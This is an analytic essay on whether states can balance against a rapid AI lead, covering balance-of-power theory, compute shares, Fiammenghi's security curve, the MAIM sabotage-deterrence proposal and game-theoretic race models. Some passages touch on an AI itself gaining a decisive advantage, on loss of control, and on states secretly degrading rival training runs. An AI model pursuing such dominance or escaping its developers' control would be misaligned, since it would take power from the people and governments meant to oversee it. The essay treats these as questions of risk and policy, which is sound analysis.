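# Balancing, bandwagoning and alliance behavior under rapid AI power shifts

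## Balancing, bandwagoning and alliances: the basic ideas

The balance of power is among the oldest ideas in the study of international politics. Its proponents hold that when one state becomes strong enough to dominate the others, the others resist by building up their own strength or by allying, so that no state stays on top permanently. Scholars developed the idea largely from centuries of European wars, in which power rested on population, territory, industry and armies. Those grow slowly, and rivals can mostly see them growing. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be a different kind of power because the best systems improve within months, a handful of companies build them, and outsiders have trouble judging what they can do. Scholars and officials therefore disagree about whether states can still balance in time, whether weaker states will side with the leader instead, and whether alliances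 hold when one member has nearly all of the technology.

### Why balances form

The modern argument owes most to Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist whose 1979 book set it out. He began from what he called anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. A state in danger has no world government to turn to, and no court can force a strong state to keep its word, so a state that wants to survive must see to its own safety. Power is also relative, so a gain by one state leaves its neighbors weaker even if nothing about them has changed.

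If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, its leaders may mean no harm, but their successors might, and no other state could stop them. Waltz wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that "unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others." The other states therefore arm or join forces, and if they can choose between two camps, they prefer the weaker one because the stronger one threatens them. A balance tends to result from each state looking after itself, even if no government wants one for its own sake. Waltz cites how other states reacted when Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV and Napoleon of France, and Wilhelm II and Hitler of Germany sought dominance.

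Waltz qualified the prediction heavily. He thought states would one day restore a disrupted balance, but nobody could derive the date from his theory, which deals with the pressures on states and leaves open how governments respond to them. Almost any delay is therefore consistent with the theory, which matters little as long as the delay does little harm. When he wrote this, the United States had had no equal for almost a decade. Waltz considered such a situation the least durable, because a dominant power takes on too many tasks abroad and because weaker states worry about its future conduct even when it behaves with restraint. His colleague William Wohlforth, whom he cites, agreed that a balance would return but expected a long wait. Waltz also granted that a dominant power can suppress balancing among the states it leads, as the United States did in Europe.

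### What a weaker state can do

Internal balancing means responding to a stronger or threatening state by building up one's own capabilities. For example, the Soviet Union raced to build an atomic bomb after Hiroshima and tested one in August 1949. External balancing means allying with others against such a state. Austria and Prussia sent troops with Napoleon into Russia in 1812, but in 1813 they joined Russia and Britain to drive him back into France.

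Both kinds of balancing, arming and forming alliances, are slow, but for different reasons. A weapons program needs money, engineers and usually years, but it does not depend on another government's promises. Signing an alliance can be quick, but its members first have to agree on who the threat is and who will pay, and each has some reason to leave the fighting to the others.

An alliance is an agreement between states to support one another, usually with armed force, against some third party. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024) describes alliances as usually temporary arrangements against a specific common threat. The wartime partnership of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union fits that description well, since it broke up soon after Germany's defeat. The alliances that the United States made in the Cold War are the exception, and McCallion calls them seemingly permanent. NATO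 has outlived the Soviet Union by more than thirty years. Waltz argued that it survived mainly because the United States wanted it to, which implies that an alliance with one dominant member lasts as long as that member wants it to.

Bandwagoning means aligning with the stronger or more threatening side, for safety or for gain. Hungary and Romania did this in November 1940, when they signed Germany's Tripartite Pact five months after the fall of France. *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging* (Kuik, 2024) describes balancing as rejecting a rising power and bandwagoning as accepting it. In this account, a state that bandwagons cannot counter the rising power and hopes to gain from it, or at least to be left alone.

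So balancing and bandwagoning predict opposite responses to the same event. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), Stephen Walt compared the two and objected that both are usually based only on who is strongest, which he thought produced faulty predictions. His balance-of-threat theory adds other reasons for fear.

Much of policy depends on whether states mostly balance or mostly bandwagon. Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) describes what follows in each case. If states mostly balance, an aggressor meets resistance wherever it pushes, and a prudent great power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests are at stake. If they mostly bandwagon, small disturbances spread through the system and grow into large ones. An early lead then reinforces itself, because each state that joins the leader makes it harder for the next to hold out.

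Many governments try to avoid both balancing and bandwagoning by hedging, which means keeping ties to more than one great power so as not to depend wholly on any one. *Getting hedging right* (Kuik 2021) defines hedging as seeking insurance when both the stakes and the uncertainty are high. In this account, the state avoids taking sides and pursues opposite measures toward the competing powers so that it has a position to fall back on. Malaysia is a standard case. It trades heavily with China and trains with American forces, and Kuik's *Explaining Hedging* traces its neutrality between the two powers back to the 1970s. *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik 2026) claims that hedging is the most common behavior of states below great-power rank when they face uncertainty. If so, the debate between balancing and bandwagoning is about a choice that most states put off for as long as they can. They can put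 it off only while at least two powers are worth having ties with and none forces them to choose.

### Time to balance

Balancing of either sort takes several steps, each of which takes time. A state has to notice that another has become stronger, then judge how large the gain is and what the other might do with it. Its government must then decide how to respond, which means finding money and persuading a parliament or a set of partners. Finally, it must build the capability or conclude the alliance. It has to finish all of this before the shift becomes irreversible, that is, before the leader can defeat or block any attempt to catch up. Writers on AI call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate all others if it chose to.

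For most of the history that balancing theory draws on, states had a wide margin for error. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806, but Prussia was fighting him again seven years later. His enemies could lose repeatedly because no single defeat eliminated all of them. The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to test its own atomic bomb, even with a head start from spies who had reported on the American project during the war. The United States did not use those four years to stop it.

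Ample warning does not guarantee a response, either. Waltz recalls that the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the deficiencies of European forces, and that European governments were determined to remedy them but achieved little. The episode is a poor test of balancing, because those governments were allies of the United States and had little to fear from it. It better illustrates how governments can recognize a military weakness and still make little progress in correcting it.

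A fast enough gain in AI would leave less time for all of these steps. If nobody outside could see the gain, much of that time would pass before the first step began.

### AI as a source of power

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train it by running enormous numbers of calculations over data to produce its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to a user's input. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run such models.

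The leading American companies mostly keep their best models' parameters private and let customers use the models over the internet, so a company, or a government with authority over it, can cut a customer off. But anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can take back a downloaded copy. For a state with no frontier developers of its own, open-weight models are the nearest thing to a reserve supply, although the state still needs compute to run them.

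AI could strengthen a state in several ways at once. Militaries already use it. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude, the model of the American company Anthropic, was supporting United States military operations in Iran while the Pentagon was publicly disputing with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Models that find flaws in software can help both to attack networks and to defend them. A country whose firms use capable models may produce more with the same number of people, and can spend the proceeds on arms or anything else. Intelligence services can use models to translate intercepted messages and sort satellite images in far larger quantities than any staff of analysts could handle.

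AI can help develop better AI, a property with no close parallel in ships or artillery. Segal writes that the middle powers will never catch up if frontier models continue to require enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if developers can use advanced models to build systems that rapidly improve themselves. (A middle power here is a state with real economic or military weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI.) Both conditions are uncertain. Segal says that progress may hit unexpected bottlenecks, and the middle powers hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it.

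### Who leads

The AI leader is the state whose firms or agencies hold the most capable AI systems and the means to build more. That is currently the United States, with China second and all other countries well behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries combined. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, China's largest technology company in this field, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the American chip designer. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

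The Chinese figures are less certain than they look. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country's infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on an Nvidia chip). Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all Chinese compute. If the estimate for the other two thirds is right, China's total is between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. That is 9% to 17% of the world total, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million. The United States leads comfortably at either end of this range, but a rival trying to measure the gap could be wrong by a factor of nearly two.

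China is much closer in the quality of its best models. *US vs China*, an unofficial website that restates figures from Stanford's index, reports a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The figure is secondhand and, at several months old, may be out of date. The gap is also surprisingly small given that the same site lists private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

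Part of the explanation may be that clever training can make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI cites a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that comes close on several benchmarks to one with nearly 90 times as many parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. But similar test scores don't mean equal power, because a country with seven times the compute can run many more copies of a model, for more users and purposes, and can train the next one sooner.

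Other countries are far behind these two. Dror Poleg, a writer on technology and economics, finds from Epoch's database that in August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Yet the American lead depends on factories that the United States does not govern. Stanford HAI points out that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

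The American government does not own most of what makes the United States the leader in AI. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The firms that build the newest models also know the most about what those models can do, and Segal warns that a dramatic breakthrough could find governments unprepared. If the American government can be late to learn of an American advance, other governments, such as China's or France's, may well learn of it later still.

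### The positions

Analysts reach very different forecasts from much the same facts. Some think balancing will fail because the leader will gain too fast or too quietly for rivals to respond while they can still catch up. Others expect rivals to balance anyway. China in particular has its own AI industry, can copy or steal what it cannot invent, and could threaten to disrupt an American project that seemed about to pull far ahead.

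States that cannot hope to match the United States or China receive three kinds of advice. The first is to join the leader and bargain for access and protection while they still have something to offer. The second is to pool their money, chips and researchers so that together they have some influence. The third is to hedge by buying from both sides, keeping open-weight models available, and avoiding any dependence that Washington or Beijing could use to coerce them.

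## The case that AI gains will outrun balancing

The case for pessimism about balancing starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) when a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for "complete world domination". His answer depended on how far the leading project is ahead of the next one and how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past races for important technologies, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. If the leap in ability takes days or weeks, the leader will finish before anyone else has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will make the leap at the same time and none will dominate. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible for anything in between.

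Writers who apply the idea to states mostly have the in-between case in mind, and they add reasons why the leader would win it. Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so the leader's gains come faster and faster.
2. Outsiders see only part of those gains.
3. The leader can soon turn them into military and economic power.
4. It can deny others the chips and models they would need to catch up.
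5. Other states are therefore still working out what has happened when the lead becomes too large to overcome, and no coalition forms in time.

### Where the argument could fail

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, popularized the argument that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, companies could run millions of copies and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Faster progress would widen the leader's advantage even if its rival stayed the same number of months behind. With a six-month lag, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every two months.

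Two senior figures at Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI was already meaningfully accelerating AI development, according to Quartz (2026). In September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic is describing its own work, but both statements came with calls to be able to slow down, which companies don't usually make when they want to impress customers. The claim that AI is speeding up its own development would be false if researchers' time were not the bottleneck. Testing an idea in AI usually means training models, and a million automated researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting to use them. The leader would also gain little if rivals could rent or copy the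 models that do the research.

Secrecy gives rivals less time to respond, but speed matters more, because even a rival that sees everything may have no time. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Aschenbrenner wanted them to guard their methods and model parameters far more closely against Chinese spies. Spies, leaks, departing employees and the size of data centers all make concealment harder. Amodei's September proposal that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's, would also make concealment harder, at least from any government that received their findings.

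A lead in AI threatens other states only once it produces weapons, intelligence or wealth. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a data center with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, making drones, weapons research and so on. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of perhaps two or three decades was enough to destroy a large Iraqi army in days.

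Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics should stop mattering. His objection is a good one for anything that has to be manufactured. Ten million brilliant drone designers still need motors, batteries and factories, which China has in large numbers. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where the weapon is software and easy to copy. Amodei's own evidence is about cybersecurity, where he says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape." If so, an AI lead would probably matter in computer networks well before it mattered on a battlefield. A rival with strong industry would then have some time to respond, and its nuclear weapons might give it more.

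Anthropic puts the most emphasis on denying rivals access to key technology. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that whether Chinese developers stay near the frontier depends on how many chips they can get. Washington can also withhold models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply.

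The record on denial is so far the weakest part of the argument. China's best models have nearly caught up with the American ones on far less compute, and smuggled chips and open-weight models both weaken any attempt to cut others off. The United States also depends on Taiwanese factories and on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, so it can deny chips to others only as long as Taiwan and the Netherlands cooperate. The argument could still survive if the next advances need much more compute than the last ones did, because the compute shortage would then hurt China more than it has so far.

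Even if all four claims are true, the conclusion follows only if other states wait for the gain before they respond. They could instead arm, ally or try to sabotage the leading project because they expect a decisive lead, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei have publicly predicted since 2024.

### The security curve

Balance-of-power theory predicts that other states will resist a dominant state, while the argument above predicts that they will not. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), the political scientist Davide Fiammenghi combines both predictions in a single curve. It relates a state's share of the system's capabilities to its security, meaning its chance of survival.

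At first the curve rises, because a weak state that gains power can deter its enemies and becomes worth having as an ally, and its enemies don't yet fear it enough to unite. Past a certain point the curve falls, and more power makes the state less safe. Its allies, safe from their old enemies, start to worry more about the state's control over them. Some leave, which encourages its rivals, and neutral states see that they may soon have nobody left to side with against it. If the state keeps growing, it reaches a second point at which no coalition could defeat it. Other states then bandwagon, and the curve rises again.

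Fiammenghi puts the first point, the security threshold, at about a third of the system's military capabilities. He takes the figure from a study of how Europe's great powers reacted to strong continental states, and he calls it preliminary. The second point, the absolute security threshold, would be 50% if forming and running alliances took no resources. Because it does take some, he sets the threshold at about 45%.

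The distance between the two thresholds is short. A state with a third of all capabilities has half as much as everyone else combined, and a state with 45% has about 82% as much. To get from the first threshold to the second, a state has to grow by about 64% relative to the rest. If it outgrows them by 3% a year, that takes almost 17 years, which gives them plenty of time to arm and find allies. If it doubles relative to them every year, it takes less than nine months, compared with the four years that the Soviet Union needed for its atomic bomb.

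This arithmetic adds to Fiammenghi's theory, because his curve does not include time. A state can move along it in either direction or stand still. He does say that balancing fails if a state's rise is "too rapid to allow effective opposition", and his account of American primacy comes close to an example. He argues that the United States passed the absolute threshold when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, and that other states had little choice but to accept it. The American share jumped because a rival fell apart, whereas an AI leader would have to pass the threshold through its own growth, with its main rival intact and watching.

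The curve also fits AI poorly. Fiammenghi treats internal balancing as relatively ineffective, but China would most likely respond to an American lead by building its own chips and models. His thresholds are also shares of military capability. The United States already holds far more than 45% of the world's AI compute, yet China has not bandwagoned. The curve can therefore apply only once AI has changed the military balance, so the argument depends on how fast a lead in models becomes a lead in weapons.

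Fiammenghi warns against simply counting the states on each side, which weakens the argument as people usually put it. Many small states sided with Napoleon, and Austria fought him almost alone in 1809, but the danger to France came from the resistance of a few great powers. By the same reasoning, an AI leader must be beyond the reach of its strongest single rival to be safe, even if no coalition has formed against it.

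### Leading a coalition

People who expect a decisive lead disagree about who should have it. Bostrom wrote about projects, which could belong to a company or a government, and thought the AI itself might end up with the advantage. He wanted any superintelligence to serve all of humanity. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take over the work and wanted the United States to win. Close allies would help build the technology, much as Britain joined the atomic bomb project, and other countries would receive its peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

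In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to "achieve robust military superiority" (quoted in the newsletter Nonzero). The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the democracies had the upper hand.

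He still supports the coalition but has added conditions. In a later essay, which The Decoder summarizes, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. By June 2026 he wanted members to share chips freely, defend one another with AI and reject AI-powered repression, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. Countries that are not natural partners could join if they met the standards, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join. He also wanted to put pressure on countries to join by making membership increasingly attractive and staying outside less so.

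Amodei's proposed coalition is designed to encourage bandwagoning, and Fiammenghi's theory suggests a weakness in it. He discusses leaders that pay other states not to oppose them, as the United States did when it financed Europe's recovery after 1945. The payments make sense while other states can still oppose the leader. Once it is too strong to oppose, it has much less reason to keep paying. Other states can foresee this and may refuse the bargain at the start, or take the benefits and leave while they still can. Amodei's promise that members keep their sovereignty does not solve the problem, because members can rely on it less as the leader grows stronger. The coalition would be more believable if members held something the leader could not replace, such as the chip factories.

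In September 2026 Amodei changed his advice on speed. He now believed that companies must slow the improvement of their models, and he proposed three steps: the outside evaluators, which Anthropic adopted on its own; limits agreed among companies in democratic countries; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He still wanted the United States to keep its lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes the tension between these aims, since too much caution could let China close the gap, and reports that President Trump opposes slowing down for that reason. Aschenbrenner had also treated a lead as time that the United States could use for safety. Using it that way would give rivals time to catch up, so a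 leader that followed this advice would be less likely to outrun balancing.

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy as contrary to American interests. He thinks developers are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them, so the winner of the race would gain no usable advantage.

### What experts expect by 2035

Foreign policy specialists are split almost evenly on whether a few states will keep the ability to build frontier AI. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a CFR survey that drew 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026. CFR recruited people by email from its own members and from a network of similar institutes abroad, and did not claim that the sample was representative. Among respondents who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older.

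Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two scales, one for how many actors could build frontier systems and one for how far countries would share common rules. The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, combines the two into four worlds:

| | Two or three actors can build frontier AI | Dozens can |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries share enforceable rules** | Regulated bipolarity | Inclusive governance |
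| **Each major country has its own rules** | Contested hegemony | Fragmented multipolarity |

More than 80% of respondents expected fragmented rules, so less than a fifth chose either of the two scenarios with common rules. On capability, 46% expected concentration and 54% expected dispersion, and only a tenth answered near the middle. At least a quarter must therefore have chosen contested hegemony (concentrated capability and fragmented rules) and at least a third fragmented multipolarity (dispersed capability and fragmented rules).

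In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal think the split on capability probably reflects two views of the technology. Some respondents expect better models to keep requiring ever more compute, which keeps them expensive and limited to a few actors. Others expect breakthroughs that make frontier models small and cheap. This is much the same as the disagreement over whether a leader can deny others the means to catch up.

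Age made a large difference. Only 32% of those aged 65 and over expected concentration, against 61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64, so the small majority for diffusion came from the oldest group. The figures are weak evidence that respondents expected a single dominant state, because someone who expected the United States and China to be evenly matched in 2035, each balancing the other, would also have chosen concentration.

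## The case that rivals will balance anyway

Analysts who expect balancing to survive AI argue that China can balance the United States without matching its best models. China only has to stop the United States from turning its lead into dominance, either by staying close behind or by making a bid for dominance too dangerous. It has several ways to do each, and the United States would have to defeat all of them.

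### Staying close behind

A follower can copy what worked and skip the experiments that failed. It can read published research, hire people who know the leader's methods and study open-weight models. The usual example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that R1 took considerably less money and hardware than American frontier models, partly because of better algorithms, and that it surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. But leaders can copy followers too, and American companies could apply DeepSeek's published methods with far more compute.

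A rival can also learn directly from the leader's models through distillation. It puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It gets part of the stronger model's ability without paying for the research behind it. This only works if the rival can query the stronger model. A company can prevent it by keeping its newest system for internal use, and the American order of June 2026 showed that Washington can also cut off access to models after their release.

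Theft gives rivals more, because they get the model's parameters themselves. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that capable states may manage it even against strict security. Isolating computers from the internet and watching staff closely would help, but these measures might put off talented researchers, and concentrating the work in a few secure places would make the project easier to destroy. An American project therefore lets rivals keep pace if spies can get in, and gives them more reason to attack if spies can't. But theft helps rivals keep pace less than this suggests, because a thief gets one version of the model and none of the compute needed to run millions of copies. If the leader improves its model every couple of months, the thief also has to keep stealing.

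### Using weaker models more widely

How much power a country gets from AI also depends on how many of its firms, factories and military units use it. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts consider wide application as important as model capability. He gives some reasons to think they are right: scientists still have to validate discoveries, and factories have to make the goods. He also expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single advance puts one side ahead in everything. Other RAND researchers argue that countries that reach advanced AI later could still pull ahead if they cope better with the disruption it causes.

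Wide use can make up for a model that is somewhat slower or less reliable, but it may not make up for one that lacks an ability altogether. If only the leader's model can find a certain kind of flaw in military software, a rival gains little by giving a weaker model to every unit in its army.

### Nuclear weapons

A state that can destroy American cities in retaliation for an attack can fall well behind in AI and still be fairly safe from conquest. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it came as a sudden leap and could also undermine nuclear retaliation.

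Analysts disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some fear AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if superintelligence were behind them. Edward Geist expects AI to improve deception, which would help states hide their weapons, according to Lonergan's (2025) summary of his view in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

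A state with a secure nuclear arsenal can believably threaten to use it against an invader, but much less believably against a leading state that simply outgrows its rivals or wins over their partners.

### Balancing by sabotage

Besides arming and finding allies, a state can restore a balance by damaging the leader's assets. This suits a fast race because a state that would need years to build a competing data center might disable the leader's in days if it has prepared the attack.

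Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It works in three steps:

1. Each great power watches the others' AI projects for a bid for dominance. The clearest sign would be what the theory calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems.
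2. A state that sees such a bid threatens to interfere and, if the project continues, does so with increasing force. It might begin by secretly degrading the rival's training runs and end by physically destroying data centers.
3. Because every state expects this response, none makes the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a crude version of this arises without agreement, since no great power would let a rival become unbeatable without trying to stop it. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on which acts would provoke which responses, building data centers away from cities and letting others verify what happens inside them.

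*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. But the United States was stronger than Iran, and balancing requires a weaker state to attack one that can hit back harder. China and Russia could perhaps take that risk because their nuclear weapons limit how far the United States would go in reply, but few other countries could.

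### Whether sabotage can deter

Rivals can't balance against a bid for superintelligence unless they notice it. Lonergan doubts that a state could define reliable signs that a rival is close to superintelligence, which nobody has seen. She also questions whether there will be a clear threshold, and whether a state that crossed it could quickly use the result militarily. Arnold describes two errors that could follow. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a sprint toward superintelligence and attack. Or China might find a much better design for its models, and the United States might miss it because it was counting chips and data centers. Spying could reduce these errors, but an agent who can check on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

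Hendrycks and Khoja answered Arnold and other critics two months before Lonergan wrote. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The first reply defends MAIM against the charge of causing the danger, but sabotage would be no more effective, because a state has to detect a bid before it can stop it.

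Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the red line for AI be a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation with full autonomy. They also think a vague red line can still work. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

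The comparison makes MAIM look more workable than it is. Everyone notices a blackout, whereas automated research happens inside a company and increases gradually. The acceleration that Amodei reported in September 2026 already falls somewhere between assistance and full autonomy, and a foreign intelligence service would have to judge how much more to tolerate.

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney also argue that victims of sabotage may not know who did it, whereas a nuclear attack would be easier to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a project that expects sabotage has reason to hold back whoever the saboteur is. That is right about stopping the project, but they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that can't tell a Chinese warning from a Russian one, or from an ordinary software fault,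 will not know what to stop doing or whom to negotiate with.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, doubt that even a believable threat would deter, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They are claiming less than deterrence, but the delay may be enough for balancing if other states use the time to arm or find allies.

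Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could carry out the threat. He writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja see a much easier target. They argue that the largest data centers are too big and hot to hide underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different tasks. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but delaying its most advanced project might take only a few, at least while that project depends on a handful of sites. Lonergan, despite her doubts, also accepts that credible threats to power supplies, data centers and access to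 chips could influence a rival.

The leader can make those targets harder to hit. Under MAIM, governments would avoid hardening their projects in ways that others would see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure while promising not to attack anyone else's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the US AI industry more resilient. If Washington took this advice, a war over data centers might become less likely, but US rivals would lose one of their quickest ways of balancing.

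There is little public sign so far that China is preparing to balance in this way. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking find that experts there do not expect China to face a profound disadvantage soon. Hendrycks and Khoja say only that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American analysts are. The reports are stronger evidence than this assumption, although a government planning sabotage would be unlikely to reveal it publicly.

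### What the formal models predict

Some researchers have used game theory to work out what two rational states would do. Each state chooses its best option given what the other does, and an outcome is stable (an equilibrium) if neither would gain by changing its choice alone.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closest to MAIM. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Both states choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come from AI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the contest more unstable. The result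 for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Cooperation to prevent proliferation becomes possible once he adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring decisive military power should also expect a race to provoke war, raise the risk of losing control of the AI and hand dangerous power to whoever runs it at home. Racing alone is then a poor prize, and the two states face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their example, the payoffs are:

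| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **State A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

The paper's table fits its argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

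That conclusion depends on the assumption that a state would get only 2 from racing alone. If it expected 9, it would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too, and if it expected more than 10, the game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. The example assumes that governments fear winning the race, and they may not. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the United States could win and use its lead for safety, would presumably choose a number well above 2.

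*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), lets the payoffs vary. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer harm of size C, which can be larger than the benefit of winning. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win later, so "pausing" in this model means developing superintelligence carefully, not giving it up.

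Take two equal states, with W = 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%. By the paper's formulas, three things can happen:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race. The paper calls this preemption.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to, as in Katzke and Futerman's example.
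- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

A fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The follower races because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This is a case of internal balancing. Critics see the same danger in Amodei's call to slow down.

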